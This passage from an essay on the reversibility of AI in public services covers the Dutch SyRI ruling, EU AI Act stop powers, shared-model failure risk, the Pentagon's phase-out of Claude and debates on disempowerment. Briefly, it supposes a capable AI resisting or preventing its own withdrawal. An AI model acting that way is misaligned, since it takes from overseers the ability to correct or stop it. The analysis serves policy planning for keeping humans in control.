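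The court held the law invalid because the state could not show that the interference was justified. It did not find that SyRI had accused anyone wrongly. The same reasoning could make it easier to stop a learned AI. The operator may be unable to explain the model even if willing to, and claimants would not have to prove a pattern of errors that only the operator has the data to find.

The case also shows why individuals struggle to get such a ruling. Two writers among the claimants could not show that SyRI had processed their data, so the court declared their claims inadmissible. The law didn't require anyone to tell them if it had, so they had little chance of finding out. The organisations could sue because they represented a general interest in privacy.

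### What the court refused

The court declared that the section of the law on SyRI and the decree implementing it had no binding effect. It refused most of the claimants' other requests. It would not order the state to publish the risk models from two projects, because the claimants could seek them through a separate administrative procedure. It also refused to order the destruction of all data collected for SyRI, because the request was too general and depended too much on individual circumstances.

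The court's decision to leave Section 64 of the same law in force mattered most for what came later. That section lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud without SyRI. The judgment was narrower than *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* suggested. In that announcement, Privacy First, one of the claimants, said the government could no longer simply combine the data of people it did not suspect.

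### Did SyRI catch anyone?

Privacy First also reports that the newspaper *de Volkskrant* revealed in June 2019 that SyRI had not detected any fraudsters. The best-documented project, in Capelle aan den IJssel, supports this, though for an odd reason.

SyRI produced 137 risk reports in Capelle, which led to 41 addresses, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018), an exchange between a member of parliament and the state secretary for social affairs. In the next exchange (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019), the state secretary said the reports had played no role in the investigations because someone had filled in data fields incorrectly. A draft project report gave another explanation, that most of the information was outdated or already known. In a third exchange (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020), the state secretary said that, as far as could be traced, no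 investigation had followed from SyRI's reports in Capelle.

SyRI found no fraud in Capelle because nobody followed up its reports. It was useless in that project, but this doesn't show that the people it flagged were innocent. The lack of follow-up also means that SyRI probably did little direct harm there. Johnson and colleagues say the algorithm in the Dutch case falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but the judgment contains no such finding. Their description fits the tax authority's childcare benefits scandal better.

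AlgorithmWatch attributed 113 investigated files in Capelle to SyRI, but according to the state secretary, agencies selected those files by working together under Section 64. They found no violation in 62 of the files, which suggests that they found one in the other 51. If so, ordinary cooperation achieved more than SyRI did in the same project.

Nobody can now check much of this, because by the time parliament asked, the ministry had destroyed the Capelle results, as the law required. The rules didn't protect people's privacy either, since the Benefits Intelligence Agency had kept the source files for Capelle and Eindhoven almost a year and a half too long.

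### Why SyRI was easy to switch off

When the court ruled, no SyRI project was running. According to the state secretary's letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), no new requests had arrived for some time either, and the ministry would not consider any. The government decided not to appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved its worth to the agencies that used it.

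No payment depended on SyRI either. It selected people for investigation, and officials could still select them in other ways, so stopping it didn't require anyone to hire staff, move records or clear a queue. In Rotterdam, the mayor had already ended a project in 2019 because of doubts about its legal basis, and the city's benefits continued as before. The Arkansas officials who had to replace RUGS had a much harder task, because people with disabilities needed care hours every week.

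SyRI is therefore good evidence that an outside body can order a stop, but weak evidence that a service can survive one. It also shows that a stop can be slow even when the government has little to lose, as the case took 22 months from summons to judgment.

### Did the stop last?

SyRI has not come back, and the ruling had some effect beyond it. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began to review its own fraud systems and that many municipal councils questioned theirs.

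The cooperation that SyRI supported continued after the system was stopped. In the April 2020 letter, the state secretary said the intervention teams, in which agencies investigate fraud together, should carry on, and announced plans for a new instrument with better safeguards. Berkhout, ten Hoor and colleagues found in *Onderweg naar een toekomstbestendige LSI* (2023) that 166 municipalities had signed up to the teams' agreement, though the police planned to leave. The government was still examining the teams' safeguards in late 2024, when it sent parliament a study of privacy and non-discrimination (Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over onderzoeken uitgevoerd voor Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024)).

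A broader law on data sharing took effect on 1 March 2025. The organisations that had defeated SyRI called an earlier version "Super SyRI" in January 2021. Privacy First's *SyRI coalition to Senate* objected that it would link government and company databases, let agencies exchange suspicions as well as facts, and leave important details to ministers. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) describes the final law as setting strict conditions for four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, financial crime, hidden assets, and complex problems such as domestic violence. The SyRI intervention teams are not among these partnerships.

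The final text, Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), supports parts of both descriptions.

| | SyRI rules | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Public bodies | Public bodies, and private ones if the aim cannot reasonably be achieved without them |
| Longest normal storage | Two years | Five years |
| How the analysis works | Secret | The partnership must explain its patterns, indicators or other logic to the public |
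| Algorithms | The law left room for self-learning models | No algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check |
| Human check | Inspectorate analysts, by a secret method | Someone must check that a result was produced carefully before it is passed on |
| Review in advance | Each body checks its own data | A committee assesses the legality of new or changed processing |
| Later checks | General supervision by the data protection regulator | Regular privacy audits, with results sent to the regulator |

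The law allows more parties to take part than SyRI did and lets them keep data longer, but it directly addresses secrecy, the court's main objection. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, people receive a notice when partnerships exchange their data, with some exceptions. The law's ban on untraceable algorithms would also exclude many learned models, if regulators enforce it.

Legislators also changed the bill after the "Super SyRI" letter. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, concluded that the changes largely met its requirements (Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*). A separate act of June 2024 requires the government to involve parliament when it designates further partnerships (Staatsblad's *wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*). Computable reported that the trade union and a council representing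 benefit recipients still feared new scandals.

Advance review is the weakest of the new safeguards. The court had criticised SyRI's steering group because its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in the outcome. Under the new law, the partners themselves set up the legality committee, and for most processing it can only propose how to resolve a violation. If an audit finds a breach, the partnership must have the failed parts checked again within a year, but the audit rule doesn't require it to stop in the meantime. Under the GDPR, the data protection regulator can still order it to stop.

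The name "Super SyRI" is therefore fair as a warning about how far the law reaches, but it describes the law's safeguards poorly. The ruling ended one instrument and forced later legislators to explain more. The judges never said that combining records to find suspects should end, and the practice continued after the ruling.

### Who can order a stop under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives several bodies a role in stopping a system. It treats AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk.

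| Who | What they must or can do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a high-risk AI | Let human overseers interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure; correct, disable, withdraw or recall it if it breaks the rules | From December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Organisation using it | Appoint overseers with the training and authority to intervene; suspend it if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Same dates |
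| National market surveillance authority | Investigate a risky AI; order its correction, withdrawal or recall | Since August 2026 |
| European Commission | Evaluate general-purpose models; require their developers to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Since August 2026 |

Lawmakers postponed the first two sets of duties, which were due in August 2026 and August 2027. National authorities already have their powers, but most of the requirements they would use to judge a benefits AI don't apply yet. Public authorities that are already using a high-risk AI when the rules start have until August 2030 to comply.

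Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it out of service for those who already have it. If an authority only withdrew the model office's AI, the office could keep using it to refuse claims.

The stop button must halt the AI in a safe state, but a benefits office has no such state. The Act says that developers *may* use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, so it doesn't require a backup in every case. It also doesn't require the office to keep enough caseworkers to replace the AI. An authority considering a recall could therefore have to choose between leaving a harmful AI running and causing a long queue, just as an unprepared head of office would.

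The duty to suspend is also weaker than it looks, because the office itself has to recognise the risk and give up the savings. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can instead complain to a market surveillance authority. They don't have to show that the system processed their own data, as the two Dutch writers had to. The authority has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to order the system stopped.

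The Act might not cover some of the systems that have done the most damage. Its guidance on what counts as AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That probably excludes Robodebt's averaging and MiDAS's logic trees, and perhaps SyRI, if it was a simple decision tree. For such systems, people still have to rely on courts, data protection regulators and ordinary administrative law.

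The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it ignores a measure the Commission has requested. But these powers concern the model, and the office's wrongful refusals alone would hardly amount to a systemic risk for the whole EU. Claimants would have to turn to a national authority, which can act against the system that rejected their claims without taking the model away from everyone else.

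## When many services depend on the same AI

The model office can plan how to withdraw its AI because it expects everything around it to stay normal. It expects to borrow staff from other agencies, hire people whom few other employers want, and buy a substitute from a supplier with spare capacity. It can't safely assume any of this if hospitals, banks and other benefits offices use the same AI and have to withdraw it in the same week.

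### Ten offices and one reserve

Suppose ten benefits offices, all identical to the model office, use the same AI. Each has 40 caseworkers, and all ten plan to borrow the same 100 former caseworkers from other agencies if they have to stop the AI.

| | One office stops its AI | All ten stop at once |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed caseworkers per office | 100 | 10 |
| Claims each office decides per month | 14,000 | 5,000 |
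| Backlog per office after six months | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Months to clear it with 260 caseworkers | 6 | 15 |
| Months to clear it with 220 caseworkers | 18 | 45 |

The last row matters because the offices also compete for recruits. To reach 260 caseworkers each, they must hire 2,200 people in total. If they find only 1,800, each office ends up with 220, and the backlog takes three times as long to clear.

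An auditor who checked the plans one by one would approve all ten. Suppose each office has a 5% chance of having to stop its AI in a given year. If the offices used unrelated systems, there would be about a 9% chance that two or more had to stop in the same year, and about one chance in ten trillion that all ten did. If they share a model, and any fault that stops one office stops them all, the chance that all ten have to stop is 5%. Each office's own risk is the same in both cases, so its records don't show that its plan would now fail. Power companies also lend each other repair crews, which works because a storm rarely hits every region at once.

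Taking turns would not help much. If each office had the 100 caseworkers for six months, the last one would keep its harmful AI for another four and a half years. At a net loss of $1.7 million per office per month, the waiting would cost $450 million. A partial withdrawal is much better if the fault is confined to claims with irregular earnings, because all ten offices can then give those claims to their own 40 caseworkers on the same day.

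### Fallbacks that need the same AI

A fallback can also depend on the AI it is meant to replace. Suppose the office's manual process uses five outside suppliers, for scanning, translation, telephones, temporary staff and payment software. If each has a 20% chance of using the same model somewhere in its product, there is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the fallback would lose at least one part when the developer withdrew the model.

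Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its data centres for about six hours. The failure also disabled internal tools that its engineers would normally have used to fix it.

An office can't find these links just by blocking the AI on its own network, because a supplier's servers may contact the model from outside that network. It has to ask its suppliers, who may not know what their own suppliers use. US defence contractors faced this problem in 2026, when the military told them to find and remove everything made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies often build on each other's products, so even compiling an accurate list of what relies on Claude could be hard.

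### When a provider stops working

Outages show on a small scale what a shared failure looks like. ChatGPT failed for many users during much of 10 June 2025. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people for several hours. Anyone who kept Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT's could have lost access to both.

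These outages were mild tests, because users expected the service back within hours and could put off most of their work. Providers publish how long an outage lasted, but the length doesn't show how many customers waited, switched to a rival or did the work themselves.

A longer interruption followed a US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic brought the models back, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

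The eighteen-day suspension was far longer than the other outages, but Anthropic had released the two models only on 9 June. Few customers could have reorganised their work around them in three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Even so, the suspension reportedly led other countries to renew their efforts to rely less on American technology.

### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

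The US Department of Defense faced a harder task because it had already built Claude into many of its systems. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

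| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The defence secretary announces a six-month phase-out, which would end on 27 August |
| 6 March | A memo allows 180 days, which moves the deadline to 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days, which moves it to 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order, less than a page long |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory tells contractors to remove Claude by 1 September |
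| 10 September | About 90% of the classified work has moved to other models |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Claude |

The removal affected systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Units could apply for exemptions, but only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", and they had to submit a plan for reducing the risks (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026).

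The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic tools used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*, users said the change would be slow because it meant rebuilding connections and rechecking dependent systems. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some military users were also stalling, while others prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute was over.

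The US Department of Defense took about seven months to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, gave the 90% figure in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and said that Maven, a system for analysing military intelligence, had moved off Claude months earlier. The department missed its first deadline by more than five weeks because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article based on the BBC's report. The 18-month estimate was therefore too pessimistic about the stop date, but it may have been closer for the whole transition, since the stop date doesn't show whether the replacements passed the same checks.

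Withdrawing a misaligned AI would be harder than the department's phase-out of Claude in several ways. The department could keep using Claude during the phase-out because it objected to Anthropic's terms, not because the model was doing harm. For the model office, using a harmful AI for seven more months would mean a net loss of almost $12 million. The department also replaced Claude with other AI models, so its experience doesn't show that it could have gone back to human work. It was also only one customer leaving one supplier. By May the department had agreements with Google, xAI and six other technology companies, but they might not have had room for all of Anthropic's customers at once. Staff would probably resist a withdrawal less, though, if they knew that the AI was doing harm.

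Civilian agencies could buy Claude again after a court blocked the president's order on 26 March and the General Services Administration (GSA) returned it to its purchasing schedule. On 27 October, the GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, with a 40% discount for agencies, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. An agency that had deleted its prompts and connections in March would have had to rebuild them. When someone is challenging a withdrawal in court, the agency should keep a sealed copy of its setup until the case is over.

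Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered national security agencies to adopt models from several vendors (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It also left room for a waiver for Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency (NSA) was using, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026).

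Another clause in the memorandum could make reversal harder. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, it requires a company to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI that the military depends on, even if the company has safety concerns. This protects soldiers from losing a tool mid-operation. But the developer may be the first to discover that its model is misaligned, and it would then have to wait for permission to act. A safer version would require the government to answer requests for approval within hours and to keep a tested substitute ready.

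### Control in law and control in practice

The Pentagon could enforce its order because other AIs could do the work. An order to stop using all AI could be just as lawful but impossible to carry out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence in this way without any AI seizing power.

They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI takes over the work, this need disappears, and deliberate steering gets weaker too. Strikes lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has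 less reason to listen to its citizens. Michigan's claimants lost this kind of protection on a small scale when MiDAS replaced adjudicators who had been reluctant to find fraud.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push organisations towards AI, since a firm that keeps close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. People and firms also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so the skills start to disappear before the AI arrives. Because social systems such as the economy and government influence each other, people who lose influence over one are more likely to lose it over the others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers with AI can use the money to lobby against rules that protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process, and that making each AI do what its designers intend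 would not be enough.

This argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much influence people have lost so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people would keep more of the work that their influence partly depends on.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, agree that formal authority could survive after effective influence has gone. But they don't treat delegation as a loss of control in itself. People can still take back what they have delegated if they keep three things:

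- Effective decision rights. A parliament that can order an AI to stop has these only if officials are able to carry out the order.
- Replacement options. Another system or enough trained people must be able to do the work.
- Institutions that can revise the arrangement. Courts, regulators and elections must be able to change what the AI is allowed to do, which is doubtful if they depend on the same AI themselves.

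They define disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. They therefore distinguish people's current influence from the chance that people will keep or regain it. A health service in the first week of a shutdown may control very little and still be likely to recover. A government whose ministers sign every AI decision may look firmly in control while its chance of keeping that control falls, because the last people who could do the work are retiring.

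### Is there a second try?

Every plan so far depends on people being able to act after something goes wrong. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that developers must align a dangerously capable AI on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to correct it. A sufficiently capable system might also resist being withdrawn.

An equation from Sienicki and Sienicki helps to locate the disagreement. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation. Let *Q* be the chance that, if this happens, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The chance of a catastrophe that ends in one of these outcomes is

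*p* × (1 − *Q*).

If *p* is 2% and *Q* is 60%, the result is 0.8%. Raising *Q* to 80% through better preparation halves the result, as would halving *p*. But if *Q* is zero and no preparation can raise it, only prevention helps. The equation leaves out gradual disempowerment, which may happen without any catastrophe.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society the way electricity and the internet did, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

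| Question | No second try | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI gain influence? | Possibly faster than institutions can react | Over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are costly |
| How powerful can it become? | Powerful enough to defeat human efforts at correction | Far more advanced than today, but with people and organisations mostly in control |
| Do early failures prepare people for later ones? | Not reliably, because a more capable AI may fail in new ways | Yes, because each industry learns through repeated use and correction |
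| What should governments do? | Prevent anyone from building such an AI before it can be made safe | Reduce uncertainty and build resilience |

As evidence that adoption is slow, Narayanan and Kapoor cite about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods instead of modern AI. They also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

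The Pentagon's adoption of Claude is evidence against this premise. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. Less than two years later, the Pentagon had to remove Claude from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Claude may have done only minor work in those systems, without controlling them, but adoption still took months in a field where mistakes are about as serious as they can be.

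The argument that there would be no second try also has a gap. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from a failure to extinction must be justified separately, because people live in many places, depend on technology to different degrees and can adapt. A severe disaster alone would not rule out a second try, so the argument depends on an AI that can defeat every later attempt at correction. Nobody has observed such an AI, though there might be no survivors to report one.

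For a benefits office, the dispute changes very little. Its AI can do great harm, but people would still be able to respond, so keeping trained caseworkers makes sense on either view. The two sides conflict over the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. If Yudkowsky is right, money spent on recovering from such a system's failure is wasted, and may make people careless about building it. A government that can't tell who is right should not count on reversibility for any system that might be able to prevent its own withdrawal.

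### Variety of suppliers

For everything else, a government can reduce the number of services that fail together. In the ten-office example, each office needs 60 extra caseworkers to decide 10,000 claims a month without its AI. The next table shows what happens if the offices split equally among several suppliers, each with an independent 5% chance a year of a fault that forces withdrawal.

| Suppliers | Offices that one fault stops | Chance of at least one fault a year | Reserve needed for one fault | Yearly cost of the reserve |
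|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 600 people | $1.7 million |
| 2 | 5 | 10% | 300 people | $850,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 23% | 120 people | $340,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 60 people | $170,000 |

Variety doesn't change the average number of offices that have to stop each year. It replaces a rare crisis with more frequent small failures that a shared reserve can handle. The money saved on the reserve is small compared with the $100 million a year that the ten AIs save, and managing more suppliers could easily cost more than the smaller reserve saves. A better reason for variety is that 600 trained people may not exist. The ten offices let 1,600 caseworkers go, but each year fewer of them will remember how to do the job.

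Using two models in every office works even better. If each model decides 8,000 claims a month and one has to stop, the other model and the caseworkers still decide 12,000, so the office stays above its floor without any reserve. The office can also compare the two models' refusal rates on randomly assigned claims. All of this depends on the models failing separately. Two models that learned from the same data, or that customers reach through the same network company, may fail together.

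### Limits on essential services

International banking rules generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to a quarter of its core capital, so that one borrower's failure doesn't bring down the bank. A government could set a similar limit for AI. For example, it could bar essential services from relying on a single model to deliver their required minimum. The model office, which must handle at least 10,000 claims and has caseworkers for 4,000, would have to cover the other 6,000 with a second model, ordinary software or people on call.

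A limit like this still allows the office to use AI for most of its work. It also applies to every competitor in the country, which weakens the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the regulator has to know which services use which models, including through their suppliers. The EU's DORA already requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, which regulators use to identify critical suppliers. A similar register for public services would have shown that ten offices relied on one AI and, if it also recorded fallbacks, that all ten were counting on the same 100 people to take over.

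### National exercises and emergency plans

A drill in one office can't reveal a shortage that appears only when ten offices need help at once. In a national exercise, the government could have all ten offices stop the AI on the same day, call on their reserves and try to reach their suppliers. The developer could also block the model for every participating supplier, which would expose hidden dependencies on it that no office can find alone.

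Exercises help only if someone acts on the results. In 2016 the UK government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the exercise's report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, months after the Covid-19 pandemic began. An exercise on AI should therefore end with a public list of faults, a person responsible for fixing each one, and a date for repeating the test.

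An emergency plan for losing control of a widely used AI should settle in advance who can order a stop, which services get staff first, how officials will communicate without the AI, and who decides when it can return. Ireland's health service had to work out its priorities during the 2021 cyberattack. The plan for the ten offices might send the 100 caseworkers wherever most people have no other income, instead of giving each office ten.

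Governments should publish the order of priority and the size of the reserve, though they have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as network addresses and the names of people on call. The head of each office could then see how many other offices expect to use the same 100 people, and would know to train some staff of their own.
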